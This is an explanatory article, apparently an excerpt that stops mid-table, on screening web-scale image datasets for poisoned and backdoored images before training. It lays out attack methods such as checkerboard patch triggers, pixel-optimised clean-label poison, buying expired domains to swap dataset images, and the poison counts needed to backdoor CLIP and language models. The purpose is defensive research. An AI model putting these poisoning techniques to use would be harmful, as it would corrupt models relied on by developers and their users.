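# Detecting poisoned images in web-scale training data before a foundation model is trained

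## What is a poisoned image, and what does screening before training involve?

A foundation model for images is a large neural network that a developer trains once on a broad collection of pictures and that other people then adapt to many tasks. The pictures come mostly from the web, and there are too many for anyone to check by hand. LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, holds 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, and the vision model DINOv2 learned from 142 million images that software selected from a pool of 1.2 billion, according to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026).

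In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters a small share of the training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes a developer who means to train on a dataset X, but runs the usual training procedure on X ∪ P because an attacker has added a poison set P. The attacker needs no access to the training code or the finished model.

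Screening before training means examining the collected images, and sometimes their captions, and discarding the suspicious ones before the developer trains anything on them.

### What attackers want

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts poisoning by what it does to the model. One type, availability poisoning, causes general damage. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on text-to-image generators that corrupts one word at a time, so that, for example, a prompt for a car produces a cow. About 250 such attacks on different words left the generator Stable Diffusion XL unable to produce meaningful images for any prompt. General damage is usually the easiest kind to notice because it lowers the model's ordinary test scores.

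Targeted poisoning changes a model's output for only a few chosen inputs. Carlini and Terzis put copies of a single photograph in the training data with captions such as "A photo of a kid playing with a basketball", regardless of what the photograph shows. If the attack works, the model classifies that photograph as a basketball and still does well on standard tests.

A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger, which is a pattern in the input, and an output the attacker chooses. Carlini and Terzis use a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels as the trigger. They paste it onto many different photographs and caption them all as the target class. The patch is the only thing these photographs reliably share, so the model learns to connect it with the caption. Any picture that carries the patch can then set off the chosen output. This attacker has to act on both the training data and the image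 the model receives in use. NIST lists other kinds of triggers, including patterns blended into the whole picture, natural-looking reflections, and physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings, so a screen that looks only for small squares would miss many of them.

### Dirty-label and clean-label poison

A dirty-label poisoned image has a wrong label or caption. In the simplest attack that Shan and colleagues tried, the attacker posts pictures of cats with captions about dogs, and the model learns to draw cats when someone asks for a dog. Anyone who saw the picture and caption together would notice the mismatch, but on a web page the caption is usually in the image's alternative text, which a browser shows only if the picture fails to load.

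Clean-label poison carries a correct caption, and the attack lies in the pixels. One of the test cases of Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, concerns dashboard lights. The attacker starts from a photograph of a low fuel light and writes a caption that plainly mentions a low fuel light. Then the attacker alters the photograph very slightly, so that a vision encoder (the part of the model that turns pictures into numbers) represents it much as it would represent a check engine light. Formally, the attacker looks for the poison image x_p that solves

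minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂ subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖_∞ ≤ ε

where F is the encoder, x_d the original photograph of the fuel light, x_o a photograph of an engine light, and ε the largest change allowed to any colour value. Xu and colleagues set ε to 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. To a human reviewer the pair looks right. Training on it teaches the model to attach the words "low fuel light" to the representation of an engine light, and a driver who later shows the model a real engine warning reads that the car needs petrol.

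Definitions of "clean-label" vary. NIST uses the term for attacks in which the attacker does not control the labels. *Shadowcast* would not meet that definition, because its attacker also writes the captions. Xu and colleagues require only that the text match the image. Their criterion is more useful for web data, because whoever posts a picture can usually write its caption.

Mislabelled and clean-label poison call for different kinds of screening. A cat photograph captioned as a dog is still an ordinary photograph, so a detector that examines only images can't find anything wrong with it. The caption of a clean-label poison passes any check, so *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends looking for anomalies in how a network represents the image. According to the survey, clean-label attacks also typically require more elaborate optimisation or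 more knowledge of the victim's model.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that an already trained model misclassifies it. It doesn't change the model, whereas a poisoned image changes the model during training, and the effects last. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, makes the same distinction. Poison can also affect people with no connection to the attacker, such as someone who asks a poisoned generator for a dog and gets a cat, even though no one tampered with the request.

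Poisoned images and adversarial examples are easy to confuse because attackers often make both with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes an image in many small steps, each in the direction that best serves a chosen goal, and after each step it brings the total change back within a set limit. If the goal is to raise a trained classifier's error, the result is an adversarial example. Xu and colleagues instead use PGD to move an image closer to another concept in the encoder's output, which produces a poisoned image. Either way, the image carries faint noise that people tend not to notice.

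An adversarial example in a training set is poison only if training on it makes the model behave as the attacker wants, and testing that requires a training run. Gupta and Passerone train their detector on images they call poisoned, but those images were made with PGD to attack a classifier that had already been trained.

### Embeddings, and how CLIP learns them

Many screening methods work on embeddings instead of raw pixels. An embedding is the list of numbers, often several hundred or more, by which a trained encoder represents an image or a text. Pictures with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

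cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The best-known encoder of this kind is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. Each training batch of N pairs gives N × N possible pairings of image and caption, of which only N are real. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the other N² − N. The loss function measures how well the model picks the right caption for each image from all N captions, and the right image for each caption from all N images, then averages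 the two. CLIP was trained with N = 32,768, so each step compared 32,768 real pairs with more than a billion wrong ones. After this training, CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing its embedding with those of "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picking the closer.

An attacker can poison a model by adding false image-caption pairs, which training treats as real. When a photograph carrying the attacker's patch is paired with a caption about basketball, training pulls the two embeddings together. It could do so by moving only the caption's embedding, which would not help an attacker who wants to corrupt the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis therefore use many different captions, reasoning that the model can shift one image's embedding more easily than those of a whole set of texts. In a model with their backdoor, the embeddings of two images that both carry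 the patch have a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with a typical 0.1 for two natural images.

That signal would be easy to detect, but it exists only in the model that has already learned from the poison. Screening before training requires a frozen encoder, a different model that is already trained and stays fixed, and its embeddings of the same images may show nothing odd. The frozen encoder is often CLIP. Gupta and Passerone use ImageBind, a model with 1.2 billion parameters that places images, text, audio and several other kinds of data in one embedding space.

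### Where screening sits among the defences

Surveys divide up the defences in different ways. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) has two groups, defences during training and defences in use, while *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, has pre-training, in-training and post-training defences. The most practical division for image-caption models is the one that Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, use to choose methods for comparison with their own filter:

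- **Data filtering** removes suspicious examples from the dataset.
- **Robust training** accepts that some poison will get through and changes the training procedure to weaken it, for instance by revising which caption goes with which image.
- **Model repair** works on a finished model, typically by training it further in a way meant to break the bad association.
- **Test-time detection** checks the inputs that a model receives in use and tries to catch those that carry a trigger.

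Some defences filter the data only after training a model on it. PatchSearch, which Gupta and Passerone describe, trains a model on the suspect data, uses that model to find the poison, and then trains again on what remains. Training a large model twice is expensive. Shan and colleagues put the training of the first version of Stable Diffusion at 150,000 GPU hours, or about $600,000. A screen that needs only a frozen encoder avoids the extra training run, and every model that later uses the dataset benefits from the same cleaning. However, such a screen has to detect poison without observing its effect on a model trained on the data.

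Li and colleagues assume that, before training, the defender has the dataset, public image and text encoders, and substantial but limited computing power. They rule out any method whose running time grows faster than the square of the number of examples. The defender does not know whether the dataset contains poison, which attack produced it, what the attack aims at, or the poison rate (the share of the dataset that is poisoned), and cannot observe the future model's behaviour. Not knowing the poison rate makes it hard to choose how much data to discard. A filter that always discards the most suspicious 5% throws away good data when the dataset is clean, and leaves most of the poison in place when a fifth of the dataset is poisoned. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training task, the model's architecture, the sources of the data and every published defence.

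### Measuring a detector

Suppose a dataset has one million images, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and a detector sorts them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned images that the detector flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned, here 900 of 10,890, or about 8%, so discarding every flagged image removes about eleven clean images for each poisoned one.

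Unlike the other two measures, precision depends heavily on the poison rate. On 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean images, the same detector would flag 900 of the poisoned images and 10 of the clean ones, for a precision of 99%. Researchers often test detectors on even mixtures like this; one of Gupta and Passerone's test sets has 13,000 clean images and 13,000 altered ones. Accuracy, the share of all images that the detector classifies correctly, is a reasonable measure on an even mixture but nearly useless on a realistic one. A program that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate on the images in the table above.

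Most detectors give each image a score and flag those above a threshold, so recall and the false positive rate rise and fall together as the threshold moves. AUC summarizes the scores without depending on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned image scores above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still be useless. If every poisoned image scored above 95% of the clean images but below the top 5%, the AUC would be 0.95, yet a threshold that flagged 1% of clean images would catch none of the poisoned ones.

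None of these numbers measures whether the attack still works on a model trained with the remaining data. Researchers measure that with the attack success rate, which is how often the trained model gives the attacker's chosen output when someone tries the attack. Measuring it takes a lot of computing. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models to estimate it for targeted poisoning, and their backdoor experiments took about 10,000 hours of GPU time. But recall is a poor substitute. Against ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that works through captions, *TraceGuard* removed 91% of the poison, and the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate check, Li and colleagues deleted only the poison that their filter had found, and the few poisoned examples left were enough for the attack to succeed 79% of the time. When they deleted all of the poison, the success rate fell to 1.55%.

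### Two kinds of out-of-distribution test

A detector trained on labelled examples tends to do well on more examples of the same kind. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differs from the training data, and Gupta and Passerone run separate tests for new image sources and new attacks. They train their detector on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with half of the photographs altered by PGD. To test it on new image sources, they apply PGD to two collections of face photographs, TrueFace and 140K RealFace. To test it on new attacks, they alter ImageNet photographs with two other methods, the fast gradient sign method (a one-step relative of PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that will fool the classifier.

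Good results on a new image source do not carry over to a new attack, or vice versa. Clean images from a new source can look different from those in ImageNet, and a detector that has learned to treat such differences as signs of poisoning will flag harmless images. A new attack is more likely to cause misses than false alarms, because it changes what poisoned images look like. Web data poses both problems at once, since the images come from everywhere and the attacker chooses the method.

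## How do poisoned images get into web-scale datasets, and how few are enough?

To poison a foundation model, an attacker first has to get images into someone else's training set. Most research on poisoning assumes this step succeeds. How hard it is depends on how developers collect their data. Gupta and Passerone single out three widely used methods for collecting images, those of LAION, DataComp and DINOv2. All three start with unvetted web pages.

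### LAION: a web crawl and a caption filter

The research group LAION builds its datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose recent snapshots each cover about 3 billion pages. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group's software collects images with alternative text, uses that text as the caption, and drops pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. CLIP then embeds each image and caption, and the software keeps pairs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.28 for English or 0.26 for other languages. About 90% of the original 50 billion images fail this test. For the earlier, smaller *LAION-400M* (2021), its makers chose a cut-off of 0.3 by looking at examples. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so most open replications use LAION's or similar web datasets, according to the textbook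 *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

The CLIP filter checks only whether an image matches its caption, so it lets clean-label poison through. It probably removes some crude mislabelled poison, since a cat photo with a caption about basketball should score low. But LAION's filter uses a public CLIP model, so an attacker can score each pair in advance and post only those that pass.

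Removing duplicates doesn't help much either. Carlini and Terzis point out that developers clean their data to remove obvious noise, with no attacker in mind. An attacker can evade a search for exact duplicates, without weakening the attack, by adding faint random noise to each copy of an image or changing a few words in the caption. LAION's remaining classifiers score images for watermarks and for sexual or other offensive content, but poisoned images need not contain any of these. Schuhmann and colleagues, who built the dataset, recommend it only for academic research.

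### DataComp: one pool, many filters

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) sets up a contest in data filtering. Every entrant selects a subset of the same pool of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, called CommonPool, and trains a CLIP model on that subset with identical code. The model's average score on 38 tests measures the subset's quality.

To build the pool, Gadre and colleagues extracted about 88 billion links from Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion of them and obtained 16.8 billion image-text pairs. They discarded the 19% that their classifiers marked as unsafe, mostly for sexual or threatening content, and a further 3% or so that nearly duplicated test images, and they blurred faces. Of the filters they tried, the best at full scale kept a pair only if it was in the top 30% by CLIP similarity and its image fell in the same cluster of embeddings as an ImageNet photograph.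 The 1.4 billion pairs that passed became DataComp-1B. A model trained on them classified 79.2% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on the whole pool.

The first condition is close to LAION's filter. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that the top 30% corresponds to a cut-off of 0.281 with the CLIP model that LAION used. The contest as a whole rewards accuracy on ordinary tests, which a good backdoor doesn't affect. None of Carlini and Terzis's poisoned models had significantly lower test accuracy than a clean one. An entrant therefore gains nothing by removing backdoors. In a second track, entrants can add data from other sources, so poisoned images can also get in that way.

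### DINOv2: web images that resemble trusted ones

*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) selects training images without using captions. It starts with trusted collections, such as ImageNet and Google Landmarks, and a much larger pool of images from a public web crawl, filtered to remove near-duplicates and sexual content. An encoder trained on ImageNet embeds all the images. For each trusted image, the software typically retrieves the four web images with the most similar embeddings. If a trusted collection is small, the software instead samples web images from the same clusters as the trusted images. This produced 142 million training images.

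The method is still in use. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a dataset of 161 million images. About five sixths of them were retrieved in the same way from a pool of 2 billion web images. The paper also reports that DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was trained on 1.7 billion images selected from about 17 billion.

Without captions, an attacker can't mislabel anything and has to alter the images themselves. But getting those images selected may not be difficult. The trusted collections are public, so an attacker can post photographs of the same subjects and add a small patch or faint noise to each. Changes that small would probably leave most of the photographs close to the trusted images. Removing near-duplicates works against many copies of one picture, but a backdoor attack can use a different photograph every time.

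### Buying a share of a finished dataset

An attacker who posts images and waits for a crawler can't be sure that any dataset will include them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a more reliable attack called split-view poisoning, which exploits the fact that the images at a dataset's links can change after the dataset is compiled. LAION-5B's images would fill several hundred terabytes, and sharing copies raises privacy and copyright problems, so LAION publishes a list of links and captions instead. Each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. LAION's filter checked the images that were at those links during collection, but the developer may receive different ones.

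The easiest way to replace images in a dataset published as a list of web addresses is to buy expired domains. When an owner stops renewing a domain name, anyone can buy it and return any picture at the old addresses, while the captions in the published list stay the same. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, from two data centres in May and again in August 2022. Expired domains hosted 0.29% of the images in the English part of LAION-5B, 0.71% of those in LAION-400M, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs from 2010.

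Although not every expired domain is for sale, $60 a year at July 2023 prices would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M, a similar dataset (about 75,000). A dataset can be vulnerable as soon as it is released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already on sale for less than $1,000 in total.

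The attack affects only people who download the images after the domains are sold. To estimate how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests for a year, answering each with an error. They counted at least ten downloads a month of LAION-400M and at least 29 of Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of 3.3 million pairs that researchers often use.

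Carlini and Terzis had assumed that the attacker writes the captions, which a buyer of domains can't do. Carlini and colleagues instead chose links whose captions already contained the right word. For example, to make a model classify an unrelated photograph as an apple, they would choose 1,000 links with "apple" in the caption, all on domains for sale, and replace all 1,000 images with that photograph. They did this for ten photographs, each with its own target class. For ten other harmless photographs, they replaced images whose captions LAION had labelled unsafe, so that Stable Diffusion's safety filter would block the photographs. The domains for each goal would have cost no more than $1,000. They made the replacements only in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it.

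Each photograph's 1,000 copies made up 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack changed the classification of 60% of the photographs in the first group. For the unsafe-content goal, the paper reports a success rate of 90% in one place and above 90% in another.

This is strong evidence that poison can work in a dataset of realistic size, because it comes from a model trained on the poisoned data. But the percentages are rough, since each is based on ten photographs and a single training run. All twenty attacks shared that run, so the dataset contained up to 20,000 poisoned images, or about 0.005%. LAION-400M's makers checked only links and captions for duplicates, but a developer who compared the downloaded images would easily have found a picture that appeared 1,000 times, unless the attacker had varied the copies.

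Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack, on datasets made from periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. The attacker edits a page just before the snapshot, so the snapshot keeps the edit even if a moderator soon reverses it. They estimate that 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles could be poisoned this way. The attack mainly threatens text datasets, though some image datasets link to many pictures in Wikipedia articles.

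### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and they looked for one. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now returned different images. When they compared images by appearance, one CC3M domain with more than ten images met both conditions. Its owner was a speculator who returned an advertisement for every request. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022. They sampled a few thousand of its domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

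That search could easily have missed an attack, because about 4.2 million domains had at least one changed image, and a few hundred poisoned images could have been on any of them. No confirmed case of deliberate poisoning of a web-scale image dataset appears to have been reported since, although researchers have found a backdoor in CC3M that seems accidental.

### Hashes and records of origin

The standard protection against altered downloads is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The publisher lists a hash for each image, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. Gadre and colleagues published hashes for CommonPool specifically to guard against poisoning. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the publishers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and all three parts of LAION-5B added hashes too. The most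 popular download program, img2dataset, can now check hashes, but only if the user turns the option on. Three other web datasets came out after the warning without hashes.

Checking hashes discards a lot of data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the files downloaded in 2018. Websites often resize and re-encode their pictures, which changes an exact hash just as an attack would. Developers already lose many images to dead links. *Nomic Embed Vision* (2024) reports that only 1.5 billion of the 2 billion links in a dataset filtered from DataComp's pool yielded an image, and the experiments in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) could use only 2.3 million pairs from CC3M. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image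 to match one.

Even an exact hash match proves only that the image hasn't changed since the hash was computed. An image that was already poisoned when the crawler arrived will pass. Carlini and colleagues report that nobody saved the original LAION-400M files, so the dataset's hashes presumably come from a later download.

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025). It describes both split-view poisoning and the attack on snapshots, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). The agencies advise developers to prefer authoritative sources and keep a cryptographically signed record of where their data came from, according to a summary in Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025). They also recommend checking hashes and having data providers certify their datasets, as BABL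 AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI* reports.

This advice is sensible for a company that buys data from a few suppliers, but much harder to follow for a dataset like LAION-400M, whose images come from 5.6 million domains. A signed record would show which domain an image came from, but nobody can judge the honesty of that many website owners. Carlini and colleagues suggest keeping an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different sites, but leave the details to future work. Dataset builders therefore have to examine the data itself to find any poison that was present at the time of the crawl.

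### How few images are enough

Carlini and Terzis measured how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a CLIP model by training on CC3M and on 15 million image-text pairs from the photo site Flickr. The table shows their results alongside those of the test on LAION-400M.

| Source | Attack | Poisoned images | Training pairs | Poison rate | Success |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carlini and Terzis | One photograph misclassified | 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% |
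| Carlini and Terzis | One photograph misclassified | 15 | 15 million | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Carlini and Terzis | Backdoor with a patch | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 50% |
| Carlini and colleagues | One photograph misclassified | 1,000 | 408 million | 0.00025% | 60% |

In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, attackers usually need to poison a much larger share of the data, often between 1% and 10%. Carlini and Terzis report an average of 1% for earlier clean-label attacks. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) covers poison rates from 0.5% to 10%. On one dataset the attack almost always worked at 1% or 2%, but on two others its success rate kept rising until about 5%. Lower rates can be enough in unusual conditions. *RPP* (2026) reports more than 95% success at 0.3% when some classes had far more examples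 than others.

Percentages make the contrast look bigger than it is, because supervised datasets tend to be much smaller. In another experiment, Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned images at 300 and varied the size of the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million. The backdoor was about equally strong at every size, even though the poison rate fell from 0.6%, which is not far below the supervised range, to 0.01%. With only 75 poisoned images, the backdoor weakened once the dataset had more than a million examples. They measured strength by how similar the embeddings of patched images became, not by attack success. Larger models were also easier to poison. The backdoor never worked in a model with 1 million parameters and always worked in one with 30 million.

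Newer work also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which attacks CLIP through its captions, success stopped improving at 35 poisoned examples per target image, and backdoors worked well with 75 examples when triggered by a word and 250 when triggered by a sentence. Language models show the same pattern over a wider range of sizes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough to backdoor models with anywhere from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text.

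The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs intended to plant a backdoor in a language model's use of software tools. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000.

Dataset size may matter for attacks that target a single photograph. Carlini and Terzis kept the poison rate the same in two datasets, and the attack did worse in the larger one, even with five times as many poisoned images. They stopped their backdoor experiments at 3 million pairs because of the cost, so it is a guess that 300 patched images would still be enough in a dataset of billions. If 300 were enough, an attacker would need to poison only about 0.00001% of the English part of LAION-5B, and even a very accurate detector would flag far more clean images than poisoned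 ones.

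## How does a detector built from a frozen encoder and a classical classifier work?

A detector of this kind has two parts. A frozen encoder turns each picture into an embedding, and a much smaller classifier, of a type older than foundation models, sorts the embeddings into clean and poisoned. Only the classifier needs training, and a few hundred examples can be enough to fit it. Gupta and Passerone build theirs as follows:

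1. Collect clean images. They take 500 photographs, 50 from each of ten ImageNet classes.
2. Make an attacked copy of each photograph. They run PGD against ConvNeXt, an image classifier that gets all 500 originals right, and afterwards it gets only 9% of the copies right.
3. Embed all 1,000 images with a frozen encoder, in this case ImageBind.
4. Train a two-class classifier on the embeddings, with the labels "clean" and "attacked". They try four types of classifier, with a range of settings for each.
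5. Set a threshold on the classifier's score.
6. Screen the new data by embedding each image, scoring it, and discarding it if the score is above the threshold.

The first step is hard because someone has to know that the clean images are clean. *SAGE* cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose pixels had been changed but whose labels were correct. It also cites a detector that did worse than random selection when one of its 100 reference images was poisoned. Old, curated collections such as ImageNet are probably safer than fresh web data, but they are less like the images the detector will screen.

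The second step determines what the classifier can learn. A classifier trained on PGD copies learns about PGD, but not necessarily about other attacks. What it learns also depends on the strength of the attack. Gupta and Passerone let each colour value change by up to 0.1. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is about 25 steps on the usual scale of 255, or three times the limit that Xu and colleagues set for their poison. *SAGE* uses a few poisoned images that an expert has found in the suspect dataset, instead of copies poisoned for training.

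To set the threshold, a defender needs clean images that were not used in training. With 500 such images, the smallest nonzero false positive rate the defender can measure is one in 500, or 0.2%. In a dataset of a billion images, that rate would mean two million false alarms.

The encoder is optional, and *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with 51 hand-designed measurements. Nine describe the image's frequencies, 39 describe the strength and direction of its brightness changes, two describe its edges and texture, and one gives its distance from a set of normal images. The rest of the design is the same, and one of its three classifiers is also one of Gupta and Passerone's four.

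### What a frozen encoder picks up

A CLIP embedding can retain faint noise from an image, even though captions rarely mention it. CLIP's training rewards the encoder for matching images with captions but doesn't penalise it for keeping other details, and an embedding of several hundred numbers has room for them.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about an image's processing survives in its embedding. They compressed, sharpened or resized ImageNet photographs by known amounts, embedded them with 47 frozen encoders, and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the embedding alone. With encoders trained on image-caption pairs, accuracy could exceed 80% for distinguishing six levels of JPEG compression (guessing would give 17%), three levels of sharpening, or three of resizing. Encoders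 trained on images alone, such as DINOv2, generally kept the least information about processing.

Ramos and colleagues think the difference comes from augmentation. Image-only training typically crops and recolours each picture heavily and rewards the encoder for giving all the versions similar embeddings, so the encoder learns to ignore these changes. When they trained a CLIP-type model with augmentation, it kept less of this information. Ignoring superficial changes makes an encoder better for most purposes, but it may make it worse for finding poison.

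Adversarial noise also leaves traces in CLIP embeddings. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, attacked images with several methods, including PGD with a limit of 8/255. The attacks targeted four classifiers other than CLIP, but they still measurably shifted the images' CLIP embeddings. The shifts tended to be in the same direction and grew as the attack got stronger.

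The direction in which an attack shifts embeddings matters more to a detector than the distance, because the detector needs a shift that many images share. Yang and colleagues prove that a linear boundary can separate an image from its attacked copy if the attack moves the embedding far enough. But their proof constructs the boundary from that one pair, and a detector needs a single boundary that works for every image. Such a boundary exists only if the attack shifts most embeddings in a similar way, and by enough to stand out from the ordinary differences between images.

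Attacks that make only the smallest change needed to succeed are harder to detect. Krakover and colleagues tested a simple detector that measures how close an image's embedding lies to where the embeddings of strongly attacked images end up. Its AUC was 0.94 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.89 for PGD, but only 0.66 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.67 for DeepFool, which both minimise the change. Those last two scores are not far above guessing. All four attacks produce adversarial examples, and nobody trained a model on these images.

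*SABRE-FL* (2025), a defence for models that several parties train together, argues that noise that can fool a model should also be detectable in that model's embeddings. Its plot of CLIP embeddings shows a clear divide between clean and backdoored images, but the model that produced them had already been trained with the backdoor. A frozen encoder can help only if noise aimed at one network also changes another network's embeddings.

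A detector built on a frozen encoder may miss a trigger made of a few scattered pixels. In *Proactive Adversarial Defense*, Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2024) stamped six kinds of triggers onto small photographs and traffic signs, trained a detector on frozen CLIP embeddings with five of the triggers, and tested it on the sixth. When the held-out trigger was a set of scattered pixels, accuracy was 59% on the photographs and 60% on the traffic signs, where guessing gives 50%. When it was a small square, accuracy was 75% and 85%. Stein and colleagues suggest that so few pixels may barely change the features that describe the whole picture. The detector's lack of training on that trigger may also have lowered its accuracy.

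An encoder this sensitive to superficial changes can also lead the classifier to learn the file processing instead of the attack. Suppose the clean images are ordinary JPEG files from the web, and the program that makes the attacked copies resizes them and saves them in another format. The classifier could then get excellent scores by recognising those differences, but on real web data it would flag harmless images that had been processed in a similar way. The clean images should therefore go through exactly the same loading, resizing and saving as the attacked ones.

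### ImageBind

*ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) is designed to place six kinds of data in one embedding space: images (including video), text, audio, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. Collecting examples that contain all six would be very difficult, but each of the other five often occurs with images. Web pictures have captions, videos have sound, and some cameras record depth or heat along with the ordinary picture. ImageBind therefore learns only from pairs that include an image or video.

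Each kind of data has its own encoder. For an image embedding q_i and the embedding k_i of, say, the matching sound, training minimises

L = −log [ exp(q_i · k_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j / τ) ]

The sum covers the matching sound and all the other sounds in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches from poor ones. CLIP's loss works the same way. Since text and sound both end up near the images they belong with, they also end up near each other. ImageBind can therefore match a recording of barking with the word "dog" even though it never trained on sounds paired with text.

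Girdhar and colleagues took ImageBind's image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. They kept both frozen while they trained the other four encoders, and ImageBind's results on image classification match OpenCLIP's. Gupta and Passerone's detector examines only images, so it uses only the image encoder, which has 630 million of ImageBind's 1.2 billion parameters. It is in effect a detector built on CLIP, and the sound, depth and heat data contribute nothing to it. The choice of ImageBind is still reasonable, because Ramos and colleagues found the clearest traces of superficial changes in encoders of the CLIP type.

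In the code for Hugging Face's *imagebind model*, the encoder takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and gives the classifier an embedding of 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1. A web photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has to be shrunk first, which merges about 21 of its pixels into each one that remains. That would dilute a trigger made of isolated pixels, although a model that later trains on larger images might still learn it. If the loading program also crops images to a square, it could remove a trigger near the edge of a wide photograph.

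### The four classifiers

Gupta and Passerone train their classifiers on 100 to 500 of their 1,000 embeddings, so there are always fewer examples than the 1,024 dimensions of each embedding. A flat boundary in 1,024 dimensions can separate up to 1,025 points even if they are labeled at random, unless the points are arranged in some special way. Perfect accuracy on the training images is therefore no evidence that a classifier has learned anything. *SAGE* calls the boundary under-determined because many boundaries fit the examples equally well but classify new images differently. Each classifier relies on different assumptions to select one of them.

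**Support vector machine.** A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary so that it leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes, with some allowance for examples on the wrong side. A radial kernel lets the boundary curve. It measures how close two embeddings are:

K(a, b) = exp(−γ ‖a − b‖²)

The score of a new image x is

f(x) = Σ α_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b

where y_i is +1 if training image x_i is an attacked one and −1 if it is clean. Training sets the offset b and the weights α_i, which lie between 0 and a limit C. Images with a weight of 0 have no influence, and the rest are the support vectors. The SVM flags x if f(x) is above the threshold, which is 0 by default. Gupta and Passerone use C = 1 and γ = 1.

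For embeddings a and b of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(a, b). With γ = 1, the kernel is exp(−2(1 − cos(a, b))), so a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.82 and a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.37. Suppose six training images have the following invented cosine similarities to a new image.

| Training image | Label | Cosine with new image | Kernel value |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Attacked | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Attacked | 0.9 | 0.82 |
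| 3 | Clean | 0.5 | 0.37 |
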